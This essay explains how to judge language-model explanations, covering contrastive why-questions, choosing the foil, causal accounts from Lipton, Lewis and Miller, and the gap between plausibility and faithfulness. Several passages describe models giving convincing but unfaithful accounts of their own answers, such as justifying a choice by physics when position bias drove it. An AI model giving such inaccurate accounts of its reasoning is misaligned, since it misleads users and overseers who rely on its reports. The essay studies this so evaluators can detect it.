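# Judging how well language models explain: contrastive and causal explanations and their faithfulness

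## What it means for a language model to explain something

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Many of the questions people ask these models begin with "why". An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and in everyday cases it gives some information about causes, as in "the pipe burst because the water in it froze". Researchers have worked on getting computers to explain themselves since the expert systems of the 1980s, in a field now called explainable AI. For much of that time, a system produced a label or a score, and a separate tool produced the explanation. A language model writes both its answer and the explanation in fluent prose, often in the same sentence.

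Language models can explain their answers in natural language, which is convenient but makes the explanations harder to judge. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, a survey of explainable AI for language models, Herrera (2025) points out that answering in natural language does not in itself explain how a system reached its answer. The text may be right about the world but wrong about how the model reached its answer, or the reverse.

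### The bridge and the road

In an invented example, a driver asks a model whether a bridge or the road leading to it will ice first on a winter night, and why. The model answers that the bridge will, because it loses heat from above and below while the ground warms the road.

This explanation is physically sound, and the Weather Guys' weather column *Why do bridges ice before the road?* (2017) gives the same one. Water freezes once the surface beneath it is cold enough, so the surface that cools faster ices first. A bridge loses heat from its top, sides and underside, while a road loses heat only from its top and gains some from the warmer ground. "The ground warms the road" is loose wording for a correct point, because the road still cools, just more slowly.

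Now suppose the driver asks why the model said the bridge rather than the road, and the model repeats what it wrote about heat. The driver may want a justification, meaning good grounds for saying "bridge", or may want to know what in the model or in the wording of the first question led to "bridge" rather than "road". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; journal version 2019), a survey of the social sciences, makes the same distinction. A justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. The model's reply about heat is correct as a justification but may be false as an account of what produced the answer.

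Suppose that this model favours whichever option comes first. When the driver reverses the options and asks whether the road or the bridge will ice first, the model answers "the road", although the physical conditions are the same. In the first exchange, the model therefore gave the right answer and the right reason why bridges ice first, but the wrong reason for its own choice of word. A physicist could confirm the reason about bridges without seeing the model, while reversing the question tests the model's reason for its choice and requires no physics.

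In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini, a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order, and the model correctly chose A. They then rotated the options so that "heat" moved to B, C and D in turn, and the model still chose A every time. They didn't ask the model for its reasons, but the obvious explanation, that radiators give off heat, would have been a true statement about radiators and a poor explanation of why the model chose A.

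In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each letter in turn on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy varied with the letter by 56.9 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.2 points for the much larger GPT-5.2. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer showed almost no effect. In Chinese, however, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points even when it was prompted to think step by step. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports mostly small effects of listing order, except in gpt-5-mini, which favoured the first-listed option in one question format and the last-listed in two others. A large recent model that answers in English is therefore unlikely to prefer the first-named option, although Li and colleagues tested lettered options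 and sets of documents, and the driver's question is neither.

Familiar wording, as well as the position of the options, could influence a model's answer. The Weather Guys mention that drivers in cold climates know the road sign "bridge freezes before road". A model might repeat that phrase and add the physics afterwards. Reversing the two options would not reveal this.

In "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact (what happened or what someone said) and Q is the foil (the alternative to it). In the question about the world, the fact is that the bridge ices first and the foil is that the road does. In the question about the model, the fact is the answer "bridge" and the foil is the answer "road". A contrastive explanation shows why the fact holds rather than a particular foil by citing a difference-making cause, one that is present for the fact and has no counterpart for the foil. The philosopher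 Peter Lipton called this requirement the difference condition. The cold air under the bridge meets it, but the cold air above the bridge does not, because the same air lies over the road. A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer, as distinct from its explanation of something in the world.

### What "cause" means

The model's answer contains a causal claim, a statement that changing one thing would change another. This is stronger than a statement that two things occur together. For example, bridges that ice early tend to have warning signs beside them, but removing the signs would not prevent the ice.

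Some philosophers define causation as an effect's dependence on its cause, while others define it as a cause passing something, such as energy, to the thing it acts on. The most useful theory for judging explanations is the interventionist one, a dependence theory that James Woodward set out in 2003. It holds that X causes Y if changing X, with other things held fixed, would change Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) defines causation as a relation between variables, each of which can take at least two values. "X causes Y" is true if and only if some possible intervention on X would change the value of Y or its probability distribution. An intervention is a manipulation of X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. The standard example of an intervention is a randomised experiment.

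Let X be what lies beneath the driving surface, air or earth, and let Y be the time at which the surface reaches freezing point. If engineers packed earth against the underside of the bridge, the surface would cool more slowly, so X causes Y. The claim can be true even if nobody does this. But if the engineers also switched on a heater in the bridge deck that night, the slower cooling would not show that the earth had any effect, because the heater alone could have caused it.

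The definition also applies to the model. Let X be the order in which the question names the two options, and let Y be the model's answer. Intervening on X takes almost no effort, since the driver only has to retype the question. A question changed to see whether and how the model's answer changes is called a counterfactual input. The clause about probability matters here because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A new order that lowers the chance of "bridge" from 90 per cent to 60 per cent has an effect, even if the next answer is "bridge" again.

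A counterfactual input, which changes a possible cause, is easy to confuse with a foil, which is a different outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate counterfactual and contrastive explanations. A counterfactual explanation identifies a minimal change to the input that would lead to another outcome, while a contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes. The distinction is less clear when only two answers are possible, as with the bridge and the road.

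The interventionist reading also shows why a true statement can fail to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. He would not get pregnant if he stopped taking them either, so the pills explain nothing. Similarly, the heat loss under the bridge is real and relevant, but it does not explain the answer of a model that always picks the first-named option, because that answer does not depend on it.

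Causal claims also hold over a range. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring until someone stretches it far enough to break it. The claim about the bridge depends on the ground being warmer than the air, so an answer that is right for tonight could be wrong as a rule for every winter night.

### What people expect from an explanation

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because he thought most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. His first finding is that people's explanations are contrastive. People ask why one event happened instead of another they had in mind, called the foil, even when they leave the foil unsaid. In his example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the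 foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

The driver's question includes its foil, the road. If the driver had asked only why the bridge will ice tonight, the foil might have been last night, when the bridge stayed clear, and the right answer would have been the drop in temperature. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. They hold that some why-questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, concern a plain fact and need an unbroken causal account.

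The second finding is that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a very large number, and various biases affect the choice. So an omission in a model's answer is not automatically a fault. The model did not mention moisture, although neither surface would freeze without it. But the driver wanted to know about a difference between the bridge and the road, and moisture is common to both.

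Miller adds that people find statistical explanations less satisfying than causal ones. "Bridges usually ice first" may be true and useful, but it doesn't explain why they do. He also describes explanation as social, because the explainer adapts it to what the listener seems to believe already. For example, a highway engineer would want a more detailed explanation than a driver would.

All this concerns the explanations people give one another and accept. It helps in judging whether an explanation is relevant but is little help in judging whether it is true, because people also accept false explanations. Miller allows that when the aim is to win a user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may sometimes work better than a more likely one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) is much more critical, calling the pursuit of convincing explanations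 an ethical issue.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

A convincing explanation may misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Faithfulness is how accurately a self-explanation reflects what produced the model's answer. The driver may find the sentence about heat loss highly plausible, but it is faithful only if heat loss influenced the model's answer.

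Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has no warning, and the error has legal consequences. They suggest that this may be the worst case. This seems right, because an explanation that looked odd would at least make the judge hesitate.

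People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully, because they would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. People who rate explanations are therefore rating plausibility, even if the rating form calls it something else. Usefulness is not a reliable sign of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in the input as the grounds for a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although by design the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach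 their goals, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

An answer key also can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. Suppose the model had answered "the road, because dark asphalt loses heat faster than concrete", and its answer really did depend on the asphalt. The explanation would correctly tell the driver why the model gave that answer, even though it misinformed them about the road. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning against confusing faithfulness with giving the correct argument for the task. Herrera uses a separate word, truthfulness, for agreement with outside facts.

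A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong because the model generates it like any other text, with its earlier answer as part of the input. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a justification at the level of content, not a trace of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). It adds that people have no access to the workings of their brains either when they explain themselves. Unlike an explanation given afterward, a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, can influence that answer, though it does not necessarily do so.

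There is also no record of the real process to compare with the model's account. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training are "inscrutable" to its developers.

The same gap exists when language models explain people's decisions. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes between predicting what a person will choose, writing a believable rationale for the choice, and identifying what shaped it. Success at either of the first two does not show that a model has identified what shaped the choice.

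Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be unfaithful somewhere, since it simplifies the process it describes, so they ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input. The radiator question supports this view. In the three rotated versions, Phi-3-mini gave "heat" a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option in first position received practically all the rest. The meaning of the words therefore affected the model's output, but position affected it more. "Because radiators give off heat" would have been a partly faithful explanation, since it omits position, the decisive factor.

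### Four properties to judge

The model's answer about the bridge can do well on one property and badly on another, so each needs its own evidence. The usual evidence for clarity is a rating. The rater may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model used to score another model's output. Either may use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. Evidence for faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour. One source is how the model responds to counterfactual inputs. Another is simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions.

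| Property | What it means for the bridge answer | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the contrast | The reason separates the bridge from the road | The fact and foil in the question, and a comparison of the two cases |
| True causal claims | Earth packed under the bridge would slow its cooling | Experiments, measurements or reliable sources about the world |
| Clear to the reader | The driver can follow the reason | Ratings from readers or a model judge, or a check of what readers understood |
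| Faithful | Heat loss, and not word order, led the model to answer "bridge" | The model's answers to counterfactual inputs, and observers' success in predicting its answers |

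## Working out which alternative a why-question has in mind

Most why-questions, unlike the driver's, leave out the foil, so whoever answers has to guess it. A true answer to the wrong contrast doesn't help the person who asked.

The usual example is the American bank robber Willie Sutton, who, when asked why he robbed banks, supposedly replied "because that's where the money is". Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, repeats the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, in which a priest asks the question. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than leading a good life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other businesses. His reply is true, but it can't explain why he didn't lead an honest life, because honest people also know where the money is.

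Sutton denied saying the famous line. Snopes' *Willie Sutton* (2008) quotes the reason he gave in his memoirs, "Because I enjoyed it", which would have answered the priest's question. But "that's where the money is" is a good answer if the question is why Sutton robbed banks rather than stole jewels. *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, quotes a reporter's account in which he goes back to banks because stolen jewels have become hard to dispose of.

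In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen asks why Adam ate the apple. The question could mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the last of these. Van Fraassen thinks people usually leave out the alternatives because the context makes them clear to everyone in the conversation.

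A change of foil can leave a question with no answer. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But suppose someone hears that every member of his country club has had untreated syphilis, and then asks why he has paresis. The foil is now the other members, and nothing known sets him apart from them.

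### How people choose the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people work out an unstated foil. They wrote five short scenarios and varied the context of each in three ways, giving 15 vignettes. In one, only Frank wants cooler air, the air conditioning works better than opening the window, and the air outside is hotter than inside. Sally then opens the window, and someone asks why. The asker might mean why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

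The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and split them into four groups. Everyone read all 15 vignettes and picked one of three options for each. The first group, of 51 people, said which contrast the asker had in mind. The other groups judged the same alternatives in different ways:

- 49 people said what could happen next, before they learned what Sally did (prior expectation).
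- 48 people learned what she did and said which alternative was closest to it (closeness).
- 52 people learned what she did and said what could have happened instead (hindsight expectation).

The researchers then checked how well each of these judgements predicted the foils that the first group chose. Hindsight expectation accounted for 67% of the variation in those choices (R² = 0.67), closeness for 37% and prior expectation for 33%. All three together accounted for 72%, so closeness and prior expectation added little to hindsight expectation.

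A second analysis used people's individual choices instead of percentages. It compared each predictor with a baseline that treated the three options as equally likely. Hindsight expectation beat the baseline easily, closeness beat it by less, and prior expectation did worse than it.

Besch and Gerstenberg's explanation is that learning the outcome changes which alternatives stand out. Before anyone acts, Frank seems likely to do something about the heat, since only he wants cooler air. Once Sally has opened the window, a reader can infer that she is hot too, or is doing Frank a favour. The reader then wonders why she didn't use the air conditioning.

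The result is less clear-cut than the gap in R² suggests. The predictors were highly correlated (0.86 between hindsight and prior expectation), so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. The wording may also have made hindsight a better predictor, because the hindsight group said what could have happened "instead" and the foil group chose between questions containing "instead of", which made the two tasks nearly the same.

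The study also used only five scenarios, and participants chose from three foils when they might have thought of others. They read the questions, whereas in speech the stress on a word often shows which part of the question the contrast concerns. The researchers told participants to assume that the asker knew what the participants knew, which is often untrue in real conversations. All the questions were about a person's action, so the finding may not apply to questions about how the world works, such as why bridges ice over.

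### Whether language models choose the same foil

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes to four language models: GPT-5.2, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled each model 50 times for every vignette and question type, and allowed it to output only the letter of an option.

| Model | Vignettes where its most common foil matched people's | Cross-entropy with people's choices (lower is closer) | R² between its own hindsight answers and its foils |
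|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 2.10 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 2.63 | 0.03 |

Random guessing among three options would match the majority's choice about 5 times in 15. Qwen2.5-7B therefore did no better than chance, and Mistral-7B did barely better. The two larger models usually chose the foil that most people chose.

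Cross-entropy compares the full spread of a model's choices with the spread of people's, and all four models did badly on it. One half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half, where lower is better. A program that picked each option a third of the time would score about 1.10, which is better than any of the models. The measure heavily penalises a model for almost never choosing an option that many people chose. So even Llama-3.1-70B, which often picked the most popular foil, poorly predicted how people's readings of a question divide.

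The last column measures whether a model's foils follow from its own view of what could have happened instead. For people, the figure was 0.67. In the second analysis, none of the three predictors beat the equal-odds baseline for any model. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that language models do not infer foils the way people do. For judging explanations, though, the first column matters more, because a model that finds the right foil in an unusual way is still answering the right question.

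The models were at a disadvantage because they had no room to reason before choosing. Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3.1-70B from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems. The paper describes shuffling the options for people but mentions no shuffling for the models, and a bias towards one letter could have affected the smaller ones. The models also never wrote an explanation, and a model might pick one foil from a list but address a different one in its own answer.

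### Whether every explanation has a foil

An evaluator who looks for the foil in every question assumes that every question has one. Van Fraassen holds contrastivism, the view that all explanations are contrastive. On his account, to ask why P is the case is always to ask why P is the case in contrast to the other members of a set of alternatives, which he calls the contrast class.

Khalifa (2010), in *Contrastive Explanations as Social Accounts*, also defends contrastivism and requires a foil to be something a person could reasonably have expected in the circumstances. This excludes nonsensical questions, such as why 2+2=4 rather than London being in Asia. Reasonable expectations depend on people's background beliefs. For example, Copernicus's critics asked why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting, because they thought a moving Earth would make them appear to shift. Khalifa's condition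 is close to hindsight expectation, although he reached it by argument rather than experiment.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon's main counterexample is an urn in which 20 per cent of the balls are green and the rest are red. Someone draws a ball at random and it is green. Salmon thought the contents of the urn explain this result. But they can't explain why the ball was green rather than red, since red was four times as likely, so this seems to be an explanation without a contrast.

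Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, accepts both of Salmon's judgements but thinks they do not count against contrastivism. The foil could be a purple ball. The urn contains none, so its contents explain why the ball was green rather than purple. Sober, who doesn't himself assume that all explanations are contrastive, considers the objection that purple would not come to mind, and replies that this is a psychological matter with no bearing on what explains what. His reply may protect the theory, but it is little help in interpreting a real question, because someone who knows what is in the urn is very unlikely to be asking about purple. Khalifa's condition also seems to exclude purple as a foil.

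Another counterexample concerns a piece of copper that burns green. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, shows that "why did it burn green?" can have several foils, including burning yellow and not burning at all. The philosophers Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick reply that a person may want to know why it burned green with no other colour in mind. A contrastivist can always add "rather than not burning green", but Gijsbers finds this unconvincing because a foil that covers every other possibility doesn't narrow the question.

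Non-contrastivists hold that explaining why P rather than Q always includes explaining P. Peter Lipton's example of a night at the theatre is the main argument against them. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it doesn't explain why he went to see *Jumpers* at all, which is harder to explain because he could have stayed at home.

Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides, a position that Shan calls compatibilism. A full explanation of P would include everything that made a difference to P, and a contrastive explanation is the part that separates P from Q. Nobody can give a full explanation, because it would have to cover the event's entire causal history, so every explanation people give is partial. Gijsbers thinks the remaining disagreement is only about how to use the word "explanation". Shan objects that if nobody gives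 a full explanation, there are no non-contrastive explanations to reconcile with the contrastive ones, and the distinction may not be worth keeping.

Evaluators have to specify what the asker wanted to know, whether or not all explanations are contrastive. A non-contrastivist can insist that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, but would still have to admit that the priest wanted to know something else.

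### Fixing the foil before scoring

The simplest method is to write the foil into the test item. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to do the same. "Why is the bridge icy tonight?" could become "Why is the bridge icy tonight when the road is clear?" or "Why is the bridge icy tonight when it was clear last night?"

Both versions compare two cases that could have turned out alike, since the road could have iced too. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and Determination*, separates such comparisons from questions about rival outcomes of a single case, such as Adam eating the apple or throwing it away. When the foil is a second case, the item must include that case's outcome and the relevant facts about it. A model can't explain why last night was different without information about last night's weather.

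The item should also say what the asker already knows. Gijsbers imagines someone who knows that a friend hates plays and asks why he went to *Jumpers*. Replying that the friend prefers contemporary plays doesn't answer the question, because the asker wants to know why he went to a play at all. The same reply could satisfy someone who asked only why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*.

Sometimes the evaluator has to leave the question as it is, for example because it came from a real user or because the test is meant to show whether the model can work out the foil. The evaluator should then list the acceptable foils before reading any answers, and score each answer against each foil. A reasonable way to make the list is to show several people the question and its context, including the outcome, and ask them to say in their own words what the asker meant. The evaluator can then remove any foil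 that fails Khalifa's test of reasonable expectation. A language model could suggest foils but shouldn't decide which ones to accept, since even the two best models in Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment sometimes missed the foil that most people chose.

Suppose the bridge and the road were equally damp on both nights. Last night the air stayed above freezing and both surfaces were clear. Tonight the air is below freezing, and the bridge is icy but the road is still clear. The driver asks only, "Why is the bridge icy tonight?"

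| Answer | Foil: the road tonight | Foil: the bridge last night |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge loses heat from below as well as from above. | Explains the contrast | Doesn't, because the same was true last night |
| The air fell below freezing. | Doesn't, because the same air lies over the road | Explains the contrast |
| The air fell below freezing, and the bridge has no warm ground beneath it as the road does. | Explains the contrast | Explains the contrast |
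| The bridge was damp. | Doesn't, because the road was damp too | Doesn't, because the bridge was damp last night too |

All four answers are true. If both foils are acceptable, the first and second answers should each pass, because each explains a contrast the driver may have meant. An evaluator who considered only the road would wrongly fail the second. The third answer explains both contrasts and should also pass, but it shouldn't automatically earn a higher mark, because a model could then score well by listing every cause it can. The evaluator should also decide in advance how to score a reply that asks the driver which comparison they mean, since this may be the best reply in a conversation even though it doesn't yet explain anything.

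Asking the question both with and without the foil helps locate a model's mistake. If the model explains the contrast only when the question states the foil, it misinterpreted the question without the foil. If it fails even when the foil is stated, the explanation is at fault.

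## Judging whether an answer explains why one thing happened rather than another

Once the foil is clear, an evaluator needs a way to tell which causes of the fact explain the contrast. Lipton's *Making a Difference* compares three accounts of how to tell, including his own.

### Three accounts of "P rather than Q"

On the exclusion account, we explain why P happened rather than Q by first explaining why P happened, then pointing out that P made Q impossible. This fails when both could have happened. Suppose Smith has paresis, the brain disease in van Fraassen's example, and Jones doesn't. Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it too, so the second step is false. Yet we can still explain why Smith rather than Jones has paresis, because only Smith had untreated syphilis.

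The exclusion account also fails in some cases where P does rule out Q. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude, beating Christie and Williams. If Johnson and Williams both run well at altitude and Christie doesn't, the altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. Johnson's win ruled out a win by either rival, so the exclusion account can't distinguish the two questions.

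The philosopher David Lewis proposed that the explanation must be a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. This condition works for the race, because the altitude would have helped Williams win but not Christie. Lewis's example was his visit to Monash University in Australia in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford. His wish to be among friends doesn't explain the choice, since he had good friends in both places.

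Lipton objects by supposing that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would then no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, but it would still meet Lewis's condition, because a letter from Monash would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lewis could respond by counting kinds of cause, so that the reason becomes "an invitation" instead of "the invitation from Monash". That gives the right result when both universities invite him, but the wrong one when only Monash does. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so the revised account rules out a good explanation.

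Lipton's difference condition requires that the cause of P have no counterpart among the actual events in the case where Q didn't happen. Lipton modelled this condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for the cause among the differences.

| Contrast and proposed reason | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion account | Lewis's account | Lipton's account |
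|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith rather than Jones has paresis: Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't | Yes | Rejects it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Smith rather than Jones has paresis: Smith had syphilis, but so did Jones | No | Rejects it | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Monash rather than Oxford: only Monash invited Lewis | Yes | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Monash rather than Oxford: Monash invited Lewis, but so did Oxford | No | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it |
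| Monash rather than Oxford: Lewis had friends at Monash, but also at Oxford | No | Accepts it | Rejects it | Rejects it |

Only Lipton's account gives the right answer in every row.

### What Lipton leaves open

Lipton considers his account too simple as it stands, and lists five questions it doesn't answer. Two of them are about counterparts. He doesn't say how broadly one may describe a cause when looking for its counterpart, or how to decide which missing event is the relevant one. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton also asks whether the counterpart need only be absent, or must also be something that would have caused Q.

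Another difficulty is that some foils have no actual case to examine. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is only one thermometer, so there is no second history in which the temperature did not rise. Similarly, a particle swerves rather than moving in a straight line because it passes through a field, and the straight path is only what would have happened without the field.

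The last difficulty is that two real cases nearly always differ in several ways. Some of these differences may work together and others against each other. Lipton doesn't say how many of them an explanation has to include.

He does suggest why people compare cases. Someone who asks why Smith rather than Jones has paresis often wants to know what would have been different in Smith's past if Smith had stayed well. That question is too vague on its own, because there are many ways to avoid a disease. Comparing Smith with Jones makes it more precise by holding fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities the asker doesn't know about.

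This also makes contrastive answers useful for repairs. In Lipton's example, a car is belching black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many things the engine needs to run, and removing one of those might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the fault.

### The bridge as a structural model

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) answers some of these questions by defining the difference condition formally. It uses the structural models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which consist of variables and equations. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. To model an intervention, one replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates the other variables.

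A very simple model of a damp surface on a winter night needs three variables, each of which is either 0 or 1:

- F is 1 if the air is below freezing and 0 if it isn't.
- B is 1 if there is open air beneath the surface and 0 if there is warm ground.
- I is 1 if the surface is icy and 0 if it is clear.

The weather and the builders, which are outside the model, set F and B. The one equation of interest is I = F × B, so the surface ices only if the air is freezing and there is open air beneath it. This is a simplification, since a road will also ice if the cold lasts long enough. The model gives these results for the bridge and the road on two nights:

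| Case | F (freezing air) | B (air beneath) | I (ice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tonight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road tonight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge last night | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Road last night | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Miller starts from Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, in a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015. A set of values is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

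1. The values and the event both occurred.
2. Changing those values, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the event.
3. The set contains nothing unnecessary.

The freezing air and the open air beneath the bridge are each an actual cause of the ice on it tonight, because changing either F or B to 0 makes I equal 0. This definition doesn't favour either cause, so choosing between them requires a contrast.

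### "Why P but Q?" and "why P rather than Q?"

Like Gijsbers, Miller distinguishes questions that compare two real cases from questions about rival outcomes of a single case. He calls "Why is the bridge icy but the road clear?" a bi-factual question, of the form "Why P but Q?", and "Why is the bridge icy rather than clear?" a counterfactual question, of the form "Why P rather than Q?" In everyday English, people use "rather than" for both kinds of question.

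For a bi-factual question, Miller's answer is a pair of values for the same variable or variables, one from each case. The value from the first case must be at least part of an actual cause of P, and the value from the second at least part of an actual cause of Q. The two values must differ (the difference condition), and the pair must include as many variables as these requirements allow.

For the bridge and the road tonight, the pair is B = 1 and B = 0. Open air beneath the bridge is a cause of the ice on it, and warm ground beneath the road is a cause of the road staying clear, since the road would ice if it had open air beneath it. F can't be part of the answer because it is 1 in both cases. If we instead compare the bridge tonight with the bridge last night, B is the same in both cases, and the pair is F = 1 and F = 0.

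A counterfactual question has only one real case, so the definition also requires a hypothetical one that the model allows and in which Q happens. The bridge would be clear tonight if the air were warmer or if the bridge had warm ground beneath it, so F and B both explain why it is icy rather than clear. Any cause of the ice would count as a correct answer, which makes "rather than clear" a poor foil for a test question.

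A more specific foil excludes more causes from the explanation. Miller imagines a program that identifies small creatures in pictures by their legs, eyes, wings and stinger. In his table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has four wings and a stinger, while a fly has two wings and no stinger. If the program labels a picture "bee", the six legs are one cause of that label, but only the four wings and the stinger explain why it is "bee" rather than "fly". The example is about the causes of the program's output, since having four wings makes the program output "bee" but doesn't make an animal a bee.

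Miller answers Lipton's question about counterparts by defining the counterpart as a different value of the same variable. His definition also covers the thermometer case, because a fall in temperature is another possible value even though it never occurred. If Q is impossible, there is no contrastive cause under this definition, and Miller thinks the right reply is that Q couldn't have happened.

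However, Miller's definition for counterfactual questions sometimes accepts explanations that Lipton rejects. Suppose both universities invited Lewis, and he went to Monash but would have gone to Oxford if Monash had not invited him. Miller's definition then accepts the Monash invitation as an explanation. When a question allows it, an evaluator can apply a stricter test by comparing two cases, which here means asking what was true of Monash but not of Oxford. Both universities invited Lewis, so this test rejects the invitation, as Lipton does.

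Answers are still hard to judge when the two cases differ in several ways. Suppose someone asks why the bridge is icy tonight but the road was clear last night. The air is colder tonight and the bridge has open air beneath it, and Miller's definition accepts each difference as a contrastive cause. But neither alone would have iced the road, so an answer that names only one is incomplete. A difference that works against the outcome is easier to handle. If a crew had salted only the bridge and it iced anyway, the salt would be a difference but not a cause of the ice.

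Miller acknowledges that nobody can prove a definition like this correct. The definition also assumes that the explainer already knows the equations. An evaluator with the wrong equations will reach the wrong verdict even if they apply the definition carefully.

### A rule for scoring the contrast

These accounts suggest three questions to ask about the reason an answer gives:

- **Cause:** Is it a true cause of the fact?
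- **Difference:** Does it differ between the fact and the foil in a way that helps to explain why the foil didn't happen?
- **Statement:** Does the answer say what the difference is?

A reason that fails either the cause test or the difference test scores 0, because it doesn't explain the contrast. A reason that passes both scores 1, or 2 if the answer also states the difference. The extra point follows from Miller's definition, which gives a value for each side of the contrast. In his example, a program can't identify a creature with seven legs, and someone asks why it didn't answer "spider". The explanation is that the picture shows seven legs and a spider has eight. "It has seven legs" is true, but it helps only someone who knows how many legs a spider has.

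Suppose tonight's forecast is below freezing, last night was warmer, and the driver asks why the bridge will ice over. The table scores four possible answers against two foils.

| Answer | True cause? | Foil: the road tonight | Foil: the bridge last night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because it will be below freezing. | Yes | 0: the air over the road will be just as cold | 1: last night was warmer, but the answer doesn't say so |
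| Because cold air flows under the bridge. | Yes | 1: the road has no air beneath it, but the answer doesn't say so | 0: air flowed under the bridge last night too |
| Because cold air flows under the bridge, while the road has warm ground beneath it. | Yes | 2: it gives both sides of the difference | 0: neither underside has changed since last night |
| Because the bridge has an ice warning sign and the road doesn't. | No | 0: the sign doesn't cause ice | 0: the sign doesn't cause ice, and it was there last night |

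When the foil changes from the road to last night, "Because it will be below freezing" becomes the only one of the four answers that explains the difference.

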